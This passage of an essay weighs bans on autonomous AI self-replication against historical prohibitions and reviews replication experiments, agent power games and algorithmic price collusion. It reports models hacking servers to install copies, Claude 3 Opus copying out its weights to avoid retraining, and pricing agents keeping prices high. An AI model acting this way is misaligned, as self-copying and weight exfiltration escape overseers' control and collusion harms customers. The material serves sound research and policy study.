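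Competition could also favour good values. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note that people who care about others far in the future have more reason to save, so their wealth may grow faster than that of people who want to consume now. If this gave good lineages a 1% advantage instead of a 1% disadvantage, their 30% share would grow to more than 98% after 500 generations. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not rely on this argument. People with selfish or misguided aims can be just as patient, and the most important decisions may come before saving has had time to matter.

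Carlsmith does not think a world of locusts would necessarily be worthless. Locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and any mind sophisticated enough to model itself may be conscious. Their world might also contain a changing variety of strategies, since which competitor wins depends on the environment, as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. But he would not risk unlimited competition, because he finds it plausible enough that the result would be terrible. He thinks the best futures would probably require people to prevent or restrain locust-like values, even though this could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

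An audience member suggested to Carlsmith that society could tolerate every set of values except the locusts'. He agreed that this would help if theirs were the only values with an unfair advantage. Such a rule would interfere with far fewer lineages than a single approved design would, and it would leave most of the hedge in place. It would still be difficult to enforce, because real AI systems would value growth to different degrees. Someone would have to decide how much is too much, then inspect every lineage closely enough to tell whether it exceeded that limit.

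The need for such a rule depends partly on the offence-defence balance. One commenter on Carlsmith's argument gave an 80% chance that whoever first reaches resources in space can defend them easily. In that case, locusts could take only what nobody had claimed. The commenter estimated that ignoring locusts would reduce the future's value by about a fifth on average. Bostrom would object that most of space is still unclaimed.

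### Trade between moral views

Good lineages might achieve a lot even with a small share. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will ever agree on the right values, even with advice from superintelligent AI. People now agree about health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose, and because few people have thought about morality for long. As they think further, small differences in their views may become large. Even two people who want as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain should have them.

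MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in moral trade, in which people with different values make exchanges that each considers an improvement. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering. On a larger scale, people with conventional tastes might take the Milky Way while a minority that wants as many happy beings as possible takes the other galaxies, giving both groups nearly everything they wanted. They might also find a "hybrid good" that satisfies two views, such as a society of beings who are both blissful and wise.

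The possibility of trade makes diversity more valuable than it would be as a simple hedge. Suppose ten lineages have equal resources, but only one is good, and it cares about the welfare of digital workers, which the other nine ignore. If treating those workers well would use 2% of the nine's resources, the good lineage could fully compensate them with 1.8% of the world's resources, less than a fifth of its own share. If welfare is what matters, a world with one good lineage would then be almost as good as a world with ten. If there were only a single approved design and it had bad values, no good lineage would exist to offer this trade.

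The gains from trade shrink when both sides want the same things for different purposes. If two groups each want to turn every galaxy into a temple to their own god, they have almost nothing to exchange. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this problem to grow with wealth. Once rich people have satisfied their ordinary wants, they spend what remains on whatever they can never have enough of. For some that will be helping others, but some might want more galaxies or more shrines to themselves.

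Threats are a more serious danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he pays her. If resources used to carry out threats do ten times as much harm as the same resources could do good, then using 5% of the world's resources this way would cancel just over half of the good that the other 95% could do. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Many independent lineages create more opportunities for trade, but also more potential extortionists. Preventing threats requires some shared enforcement, and MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that all sides would accept a legal system that prevented them.

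Centralising power to solve this problem would create others. If few people hold power, the right moral view is less likely to be represented among them, and if it isn't, nobody can trade on its behalf. A majority could also ban something that a minority values highly and that does the majority almost no harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want society to take great care to prevent threats, and to reserve a small share of resources for views that are easy to satisfy.

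This argument assumes that the traders survive long enough to trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse list evolutionary forces among the things that could prevent a very good future. Before considering the arguments about compromise, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5–10%. He raised the estimate because of how much he thinks compromise could achieve, but it is still low because many things could prevent that.

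### Pluralism without a right answer

The hedge assumes that values are either correct or incorrect, and gives each candidate a 30% chance of being correct. Some pluralists reject that assumption. R Street Institute's *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that there are many real goods and that they often conflict. Justice and mercy, for example, can require opposite actions, and better reasoning will not remove the conflict. If Berlin was right, even a perfectly informed authority would lose something by approving only one design. Several lineages could each pursue a good that the others neglect, and the first resources devoted to each good would probably achieve the most, much as on the square-root scale.

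In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) go further. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they were giving their own opinions. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that reasonable people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. They accept that better information settles some disputes, but others have persisted through centuries of education and debate. They propose treating lasting disagreement as normal in society, and asking "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values.

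The paper's title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a huge, many-coloured quilt. The patches are communities with different values, and the stitches are the courts, customs and habits of negotiation that join them. These can hold communities together even when people accept a judge's ruling only because they trust the procedure. In this picture, an AI system fails when it behaves inappropriately for its setting. A mildly offensive joke may be acceptable from an assistant that helps comedians but not from one that handles technical support. A single system for every setting has to be bland enough to be acceptable in the strictest one.

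Leibo and colleagues therefore want communities to shape the AI they use, systems to adapt to local context and feedback, and overlapping authorities, from individual users to regulators, to govern them. These measures overlap only partly with the hedge. Leibo and colleagues would allow many specialised systems to share one base model whose provider maintained basic safeguards. Those systems could respect the wishes of many communities and still share a hidden flaw. Conversely, ten companies with separately trained models could provide a good hedge while ignoring what every local community wants.

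Rejecting convergence also changes what counts as value erosion. If no set of values is correct, people can't object that competition is removing the correct ones, but they can still object that it is removing their own, and most would find that reason enough. Leibo and colleagues deny that their position is relativism, arguing that researchers can rigorously study which institutions keep the peace between people who disagree. But an institution can keep the peace well even as the society gradually loses what its founders cared about.

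They also distrust long chains of abstract reasoning about AI, in which small errors in the premises can lead to very different conclusions. The argument about locusts and the arithmetic of ten lineages are both chains of this kind, and the result of the arithmetic changes completely with the shape of the value curve. Their own approach relies less on such assumptions and more on keeping a balance of power. They expect both people and AI systems to seek power, and think the main danger is that one of them, or a close coalition, gains enough to overwhelm the rest.

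A lineage that cared only about growth would be dangerous on this view too, whatever anyone thought of its values. Leibo and colleagues would have several authorities monitor such a lineage and penalise it before it became dominant. This spreads power much more widely than a world controller would. But if the lineage outgrew its rivals without breaking any rule, the authorities would have to limit its growth anyway, and agree to do so while they could still enforce the limit.

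## Historical evidence on bans, black markets and restraint

A limit on how fast an AI lineage may grow is useful only if people obey it or officials can stop those who don't. Many decentralists expect such limits to fail and to leave the most dangerous systems with the worst people. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) argues that if the West banned superintelligence, research would move to China, North Korea, criminal groups and underground laboratories, so that "only outlaws will develop it". Bans on autonomous AI replication have no long track record, but governments have banned alcohol, drugs, weapons and industrial chemicals, with very different results.

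### How a ban can backfire

When a ban covers something people still want, suppliers risk punishment and must pay to hide, so the price rises. The trade passes to people who are willing to break the law and good at it. Inspectors no longer check quality, courts no longer enforce contracts, and sellers prefer whatever is easiest to conceal. A ban on autonomous AI replication could likewise leave the remaining copies running without audits, on unmonitored hardware, for operators who would not report faults.

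Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, turned this reasoning into a model. In a competitive illegal trade, the price settles at the expected cost of getting one unit to a buyer:

price = (c + A + pF) / (1 − p).

Here *c* is the cost of supplying a unit legally, *A* is what the supplier spends on avoiding detection, *p* is the chance that the police seize the unit, and *F* is the penalty when they do. Suppose a unit costs $100 to supply legally and another $20 to hide, the police seize one in five, and the penalty is $200. Five units then cost $600 plus one penalty, or $800, so the four that get through must sell for $200 each, double the price without enforcement.

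How much this reduces use depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. If demand has an elasticity of −0.5, doubling the price cuts use by 29% but raises buyers' spending by 41%. If the elasticity is −2, the same doubling cuts use by 75% and halves spending. In a competitive trade, suppliers' costs use up all of this spending. When demand is inelastic (closer to zero than −1), a stricter ban therefore draws more money, labour and ingenuity into the illegal business even as it reduces use. Becker and colleagues put the elasticity for illegal drugs at about −0.5, though estimates vary widely. They concluded that at this value a war on drugs makes sense only if drugs do more than twice as much harm to others as they are worth to their users.

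Skilled evaders gain the most. In the example, a smuggler who loses only one unit in twenty has an expected cost of about $137 and still sells for $200. When the United States banned alcohol, most legal producers left the trade, and firms that were better at evading or bribing the police replaced them. Szathmáry's institute predicts in its press release that imperfect control of AI will similarly favour whatever escapes it. Selection in the alcohol trade acted only on the bootleggers, but with AI it could act on both the operators and the systems they copy.

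Becker and colleagues preferred to tax a legal product and punish only the sellers who avoid the tax. In their example, a $99 tax would let legal suppliers charge $199 and undercut the bootleggers. Use would fall by about as much as under the ban, but the $99 would go to the government instead of into concealment and penalties. A licence for supervised AI replication could work the same way if it cost less than evasion, though it would not satisfy a buyer who specifically wants an unsupervised AI. Under the model, eliminating a product can still be worth great expense if it does more harm than its users gain, and advocates of limits believe this of AI systems that could escape human control.

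### What Prohibition did to drinking

From January 1920 to December 1933 the United States banned the production, sale and transport of alcohol, though not drinking it. Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimated consumption from its effects, using statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. It found that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to 60–70% within several years. Drinking hardly changed immediately after repeal, either because the law had already lost most of its force or because people's habits were slow to change.

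Later estimates of the law's effects differ. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. He suggested as possible reasons that buyers cared little about price, that the ban made alcohol more attractive, or that bootleggers evaded the law so cheaply that prices rose little. But Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, estimated that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause, by 10–20%.

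Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020), in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, describe a more effective ban. They report that alcohol prices during Prohibition were at least five times higher than before, and that drinking in 1934, the first year after repeal, was 37% of its 1910 peak, which it did not pass until the 1970s. They caution that the Great Depression may explain part of the fall. Mark Thornton, in a 1991 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that Americans spent more on alcohol during Prohibition than before it, as Becker's model predicts when demand is inelastic.

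Prohibition probably did reduce drinking, but a ban can reduce use and still increase total harm if each use becomes dangerous enough. If drinking falls by 35%, each drink has to become 54% more harmful before total harm rises. Bootleg alcohol could be more harmful because bootleggers redistilled industrial alcohol. In the mid-1920s, the federal government made manufacturers of industrial alcohol add large amounts of methanol, a poison that is almost impossible to remove by redistilling. Jacks and colleagues found that when a city allowed alcohol sales again, its death rate from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6%. They attribute this to fewer poisonings and estimate that it prevented 3,277 urban deaths a year.

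Even so, they think repeal probably damaged public health on balance. Their earlier paper, *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (2017), linked repeal to a 4.0% rise in infant mortality in counties that allowed alcohol and a 4.7% rise in neighbouring dry counties. This amounted to 26,960 additional infant deaths by 1939, or roughly 4,500 a year over six years. These figures don't include deaths from violence. Thornton reports that the homicide rate in large cities rose from 8.4 per 100,000 people in the 1910s to 10 in the 1920s, although it had already risen from 5.6 in the 1900s. Prohibition enriched gangs and poisoned drinkers, but the health evidence gives little support to the claim that it increased total harm.

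The deaths in dry counties suggest that people get around a local ban when neighbouring counties allow sales. In one of the hypothetical stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, the United States shuts down its AI laboratories, some researchers emigrate, and within one to four years the same work is under way in countries that care less about safety. Hanson expected a national ban on ems to have a similar effect. The story illustrates a pattern and is not meant as a forecast. If the pattern is real, it counts against a national ban, but an advocate of limits would conclude that the ban has to be international.

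### Whether bans make products stronger

In 1986 the economist Richard Cowan proposed an "iron law of prohibition", which holds that harsher enforcement leads to stronger drugs. The cost of hiding contraband depends on its volume, which favours concentrated products. If hiding a litre of liquid costs $1, hiding a litre of pure alcohol costs $20 as 5% beer but only $2.50 as 40% whisky. Thornton's figures fit this account. Under Prohibition, beer prices rose by more than 700% and spirits prices by only 270%, and production shifted almost entirely to spirits and fortified wine.

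Opioids seem to have followed the same path, from prescription painkillers to heroin and then to fentanyl. According to Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023), one researcher estimated that all the illicit fentanyl entering the United States in 2016 would fit into about ten industrial barrels. But the article also reports good counterexamples, such as American cannabis, which grew stronger even as many states legalised it. Keith Humphreys, a professor of psychiatry at Stanford, argues that potency rises because stronger products are more profitable, whether or not they are legal. The policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins points out that many smuggled fentanyl pills contain less than 2% fentanyl, although traffickers could reduce bulk by pressing the pills after crossing the border. Cowan's law is better understood as a tendency that other forces can outweigh.

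A ban can also send people back to an older and more dangerous product. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* reports that after the United Kingdom banned a range of new synthetic stimulants, users appear to have returned to cocaine, which was then found in many more deaths.

The comparison with AI holds better for concealment than for strength. The easiest AI systems to hide are small models that run on ordinary computers, and these are usually less capable than the largest models of the time. A ban would therefore tend to favour weaker systems, at least at first. But it would also favour systems that disguise their activity, spread across many machines and make backups before anyone finds them. Such systems are hard to stop even if they are not especially intelligent.

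### Restraints that mostly held

Bans often work better than the examples of alcohol and drugs suggest. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) listed technologies that she guessed had substantial economic value but that people have held back over safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering, genetically modified food and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Early recombinant DNA researchers agreed among themselves to pause some experiments. Grace concluded that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic pressures on them are weaker than most people think.

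Grace's list cannot show how often restraint works, because she was looking for cases where it did. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that most people have the opposite bias, remembering the weapons that states built and forgetting those they abandoned, such as radioactive "death dust". Some of Grace's examples also support Hanson's complaint that blocking a technology can do great harm, since earlier vaccine trials might have saved many lives.

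*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on three detailed case studies. One is geoengineering, which might cool the planet for about a thousandth of what the cooling would be worth. Nobody has deployed it at scale, and opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. But the taboo on research was fragile. After the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on the idea in 2006, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years. Korzekwa's main doubt about all three cases is whether anyone was strongly tempted. A cooler planet would benefit everybody, so no company could charge for much of that benefit, whereas an AI company can charge for what its systems do.

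Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because a state that builds them keeps the advantage for itself. Governments have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, by Verfassungsblog's count, and abandoned most of them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the combination of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which sets the rules, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether states follow them. Inspectors can look for the large plants that bomb fuel requires. The treaty has still failed several times. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without signing it, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes, and North Korea signed it and later left.

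The ban on ozone-depleting chemicals has come closer to complete success. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. A few companies made most CFCs and could sell replacements, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join. Smugglers sold CFCs in the 1990s but did not stop the phase-out. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had unexpectedly risen. Researchers used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

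Human reproductive cloning has stayed off the market without a binding world treaty. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Few people want a clone, and infertile couples have other ways to have children. Grace also cites the related case of a researcher in China who went to prison for editing the genes of human babies.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how badly a ban can fail without outsiders being sure of it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992, after defectors had described it. Korzekwa calls it the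 best example he can think of in which a government secretly broke a strong norm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes using similar human sources, such as protected whistleblowers, to find covert AI projects, along with intelligence gathering and sting operations.

These agreements also tend to have no planned end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compared the nuclear, biological and ozone treaties with several others and found none that set conditions for ending the whole agreement. Their exit terms mainly cover how one state can leave. A decentralist who is told that limits on AI will be temporary can reasonably ask what would end them.

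### Which features AI replication shares

The bans that worked best had some mixture of visible inputs, few suppliers, weak demand and good substitutes. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Banned activity | Easy to see? | Few suppliers? | Weak demand? | Good substitutes? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling alcohol | No | No | No | No | Less drinking, large black market |
| Building nuclear weapons | Mostly | Yes | In most states | Sometimes, through allies | Nine armed states |
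| Making CFCs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Cloning humans | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No confirmed case |
| Making biological weapons | No | Yes | In most states | Partly | Huge secret programme |
| Training a leading AI model | Mostly | Yes | No | Partly | Untested |
| Copying an existing AI model | No | No | No | Partly | Untested |

Cloning is easy to hide, but this has mattered little because so few people want to do it. The Soviet weapons programme was also easy to hide, but a powerful state wanted it. Demand for cooling never fell, but most refrigerator owners did not care which gas was inside. Demand for autonomous AI replication may be like demand for a particular refrigerant gas, since most companies want the work done and would accept a supervised system that did it almost as cheaply. An army or a criminal group might not accept supervision.

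Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that training a leading AI model is easier to monitor than copying one. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, and a small number of factories make nearly all of them, so inspectors could watch training much as they watch uranium enrichment. But a few chips can run the finished model, and its weights may be about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett thinks it could be impossible to prove to a rival state that nobody has kept a copy.

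Training may not stay visible either, because hardware requirements keep falling. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a training run that now needs 10,000 chips would need about 41 in five years. He therefore wants any agreement to restrict some AI research as well as chips, which would be much more intrusive than inspecting data centres.

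Other comparisons are also discouraging for advocates of limits. Verfassungsblog observes that states found it easier to give up projects that took many years to bring benefits, belonged to a single institution or repelled the public, and these conditions are weak or absent for AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) rates enforcement as harder for advanced AI than for nuclear weapons or climate change, because software is easy to copy and its abilities are hard to verify. These ratings are the author's own judgments, but the reasoning matches Barnett's. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), arms control proposals for military AI often respond to this difficulty by limiting specific, well-defined capabilities. A rule against unsupervised self-copying would be similarly narrow, but inspectors would still struggle to check compliance on private computers.

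### Contraband that can copy itself

A smuggled AI could copy itself, whereas bootleggers have to get every bottle of whisky past the police at the same risk. If the police seize 90% of the illegal whisky in a city, bootleggers have to distil and transport nine times what is left to replace it, but an AI whose copies double in number every week would recover from the same loss in less than three and a half weeks. The police would have to find and delete half of the copies every week just to keep the number steady.

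In Becker's model, each unit of an illegal good adds concealment and transport costs, whereas an AI's weights can cross a border at almost no cost. Running the copies still takes chips and electricity, however, and a large number of running copies would be hard to hide. Governments could therefore limit how many copies run at once even if they could never destroy every file.

Whether this would be enough depends on how the harm grows with the number of copies. Korzekwa notes that the risks of earlier technologies mostly grew in proportion to how much people built, so someone worried about nuclear waste would consider two power plants about twice as bad as one. If illegal AI systems mainly commit fraud, a ban that removes 90% of them helps unless the rest each become more than ten times as harmful. But Korzekwa argues that if a single system could cause a global catastrophe, even a regime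 as successful as the one for nuclear power would be inadequate.

Biological weapons are the closest precedent, because some of them also multiply after release. The Sverdlovsk outbreak ended partly because anthrax does not spread from person to person. Soviet laboratories also worked on smallpox, which does. A ban that occasionally fails may be good enough for anthrax but not for smallpox.

If self-copying AI is more like smallpox, the timing of a ban matters more than its severity. Barnett rates the release of autonomous models as almost impossible to reverse. A ban after such a release would face the problems decentralists predict, because people who ignore the law would have hidden copies. An earlier ban could focus on the few companies able to train such a model, but governments would have to act before anyone had seen the harm.

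## Experiments on AI replication and societies of AI agents

If a ban on self-copying AI works best before anyone releases such a system, governments need to know how soon that could happen. Researchers have measured this in controlled tests. Others have placed groups of AI agents under a few simple rules and recorded whether they cooperate or exploit one another.

### From separate skills to working copies

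In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, an early set of tests that divides replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, running them on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping control of the new machines for long periods. Models attempted 20 groups of tasks in a closed environment. On 15 of the 20, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Every model failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use, and most struggled to set up copies that kept running. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the tests, concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

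Allowing ten attempts is generous, because a model with only a 7% chance per attempt has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. If replication requires four such steps in a row, the model will complete all four about once in 40,000 tries with one attempt at each step, but 7% of the time with ten. AISI claimed only that a model which fails some of the tasks probably cannot replicate, not that a model which passes them all can. However, the scores may understate what models could do, because some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue.

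*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. The researchers instructed agents to carry out the whole sequence of breaking into a particular server, installing a model there and starting it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, or 6%. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36, or 81%. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33% in about seven months.

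These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. If refusals count as failures, Opus 4.6 scores about 72%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time, scores 15%. Opus 4 took full control of the server in every run but then usually failed to transfer or start the model, so better hacking does not explain the rise.

The Claude and GPT models also had no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they installed Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The new copies have Qwen's abilities and do not inherit those of the model that installed them, so selection among the copies cannot favour whatever made Opus good at copying.

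Qwen models copied themselves in up to a third of the runs they did not refuse. In one demonstration, a model small enough to run on a single high-end chip spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy launched the next without human intervention. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it after three copies.

A lineage lasts only if each copy makes at least one more on average. In separate trials with a larger Qwen model, second-generation copies succeeded in 9% of attempts, so each would need to make about a dozen attempts before somebody removed it. A copy might have enough time, because a replication takes an hour at most and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. Finding suitable servers would be harder. The researchers named each target in advance, gave it one easy flaw and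 no defences, and equipped it with expensive chips that few internet-facing servers have. Air and colleagues consider finding targets the likely bottleneck, but they did not test it.

### Ability and inclination

Palisade's agents were all following instructions, so their success rates measure their ability to replicate, not their inclination. Air and colleagues cite mixed evidence on inclination. In a 2025 experiment, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. But AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though measured ability rose from 5% to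 60% between 2023 and 2025.

Müller and colleagues are therefore right that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions, but the known experimental cases mostly depend on special circumstances. However, uncontrolled selection does not require a model to be inclined to copy itself. In Palisade's chain, each copy passed on the original prompt along with the weights, so the next copy inherited the instruction to spread. A criminal could start such a lineage with a model that would never have replicated on its own.

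### Replication on cheap devices

Data centres are few, and their owners can switch them off. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, asked whether a self-replicating AI model could do without them. They split a small Google model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. According to Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, it produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take 43 minutes.

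In a separate test, an AI program tried to spread across eight simulated Android devices and set up a working model on each. With GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the program reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but not the full sequence. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

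Gregory Kurtzer, the head of the software company CIQ, rejected the conclusion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports his objections that Anthropic's own testing software launched the programs, that they were instructed to spread, and that the target devices required no login. Critics also say that the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). If so, the model that organised the spread did not itself spread, and inheritance was broken as it was with Opus. Zhou and Freeman called the results an upper bound and wrote that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Their case for imminent danger therefore depends more on the forecast than on the trials.

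Nolan also reports a result of theirs that matters more for evolution. When small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The notes file let copies inherit what earlier ones had learned, which animals cannot do through their genes. This kind of persistence, one of the five properties that Rana and Singh want regulators to check, would let a lineage improve without random mutation or retraining. But the researchers chose the task, and the reported gain came from accumulated notes, so the result demonstrates inheritance but not selection.

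### Why the results help both sides

Decentralists see the tests as evidence that a ban would fail. A model spread across household devices has no central point to shut off, and Air and colleagues point out that further training can stop an open-weight model from refusing requests.

Advocates of limits can use the same tests to argue that AI could soon leave the breeder scenario, on which Boudry and Friederich's reassurance depends. Decentralists therefore cannot easily argue both that copying is impossible to control and that human control over copying will keep AI safe. Advocates of limits also face a difficulty, because a ban on new models can achieve less as freely available models become more capable.

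The conditions that made the tests easy also suggest a remedy that needs no authority over AI. If devices without logins are the easiest to infect, governments can require manufacturers to secure them, as Buterin's approach would recommend. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on cheap devices to take days to double. At three days per doubling, one copy would become a million in about two months if it found enough vulnerable devices. That would leave some time to repair the devices, though probably not all.

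### Thirty agents and their leaders

The replication tests involved little interaction between copies. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) studied how agents treat one another when some can gain power over the rest. In each simulation, 30 agents running on GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, could stay independent, join a group or offer to lead one.

Every group pays a fee of 1 per round, which its members share equally. Followers also lose 0.6 a round for giving up control, and the leader may exploit any of them by taking another 0.4. An independent agent pays the whole fee, so it loses 1 a round. In a group of five, a fairly treated follower loses 0.8 a round and an exploited one loses 1.2. A leader who exploits all four followers nets 1.4. Membership is fixed for five rounds, after which exploited followers must leave. The game has a 1% chance of ending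 after each round.

The threat that followers will leave restrains leaders only in small groups. Exploiting one follower for five rounds earns the leader about 1.96. If that follower leaves for good, the leader's share of the fee rises, at an expected cost of 2.26 in a group of seven but only 1.70 in a group of eight. Groups of three to seven are therefore large enough to be worth joining and small enough for departures to deter exploitation. Thirty agents would need at least five such groups. This makes Somin's argument about leaving bad governments precise, since a leader of all 30 would lose little from one departure.

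Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran five matched pairs of simulations, each lasting 20 periods of five rounds. In each pair, one simulation began with all 30 agents under a single leader, and the other began with each agent independent.

| Result | Began under one leader | Began independent |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of followers' rounds with exploitation, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
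| Leaders' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Several centres of power formed in every simulation, but they did not last. Groups grew to as many as 14 members, leaders exploited them, followers left, and new groups formed. A share above 100% means that followers as a whole would have done better alone. Leaders exploited followers somewhat less when power started out dispersed, which is modest support for decentralists, but competition between leaders did not stop the exploitation. Followers could leave under both starting conditions, so neither resembles a world controller.

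The risk of followers leaving was a weak deterrent partly because leaders could recruit replacements. The researchers also gave GPT-6 Sol, a more capable model, 1,988 of the decisions the leaders had faced, without telling it what Luna had chosen. Sol chose to exploit additional followers in 42% of cases, compared with Luna's 32%. When only Sol chose to exploit them, its explanations mostly emphasised that new members would soon arrive, while Luna's emphasised the lasting damage from losing the old ones. The researchers did not play out Sol's choices, so the experiment cannot show which model judged better.

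The researchers prompted every agent to maximise its own payoff and told it that all the others were doing the same. The results therefore show how these models pursue a selfish goal, but not whether they would adopt one. The simulations also had no reproduction. If the researchers had copied the highest earners, exploitation would probably have spread at first, but once every agent was trying to lead, there would have been none left to exploit.

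### Prices that nobody agreed on

AI agents can also cooperate with one another at other people's expense. Trivedi and colleagues cite research from 2020 in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found the same tendency in language models. Their agents set prices for competing firms and quickly settled above the competitive level without being told to collude. The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war, since an agent has little to gain from a price cut if it expects its rival to match it. Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices.

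This weakens the assumption that rivalry between AI systems will protect their customers. Hanson expected em labour to be cheap because there would be too many willing ems to conspire, but these pricing agents kept prices high without conspiring. The experiments are less informative about markets that new sellers can enter. If firms copy whichever pricing agent earns the most, selection may favour agents that avoid price wars when entry is difficult and agents that undercut rivals when it becomes easy.

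### From three generations to five hundred

Palisade's chain lasted three generations, but value erosion could take hundreds. A trait with the 1% disadvantage from the earlier example would fall only from 50% to 49.2% of a population in three generations.

Chance also has more influence in small populations. Suppose half of 30 agents have the disadvantaged trait, and each generation replaces the last. A standard formula from population genetics gives the trait a 43% chance of taking over the population. In a population of 1,000, that chance is below one in 10,000. Even if the Delegation Dilemma simulations had included copying, ten runs of 30 agents could not have revealed such weak selection.

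Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market came closer to a real test because it included selection, but its penalty for long answers was severe enough for the effect to show up in a small population. Detecting the effect of a 1% disadvantage would take far more agents and rounds. In a real test, the agents' own success would also have to determine which ones multiplied, and their traits would have to vary in ways the researchers had not chosen. Such an experiment would be a small ecosystem scenario, and its designers would have to be sure that nothing could escape from it.

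## Observed spread of AI beyond any one authority's control

No experiment has run long enough to show whether selection among self-copying AI systems would escape human control. The AI industry of late 2026 offers evidence only about how much of AI anyone controls now. Companies in many countries run models that the original developers cannot recall. But the strongest models are still on machines owned by a handful of companies, one of which recently stopped its most advanced training for eleven days.

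### Models that nobody can recall

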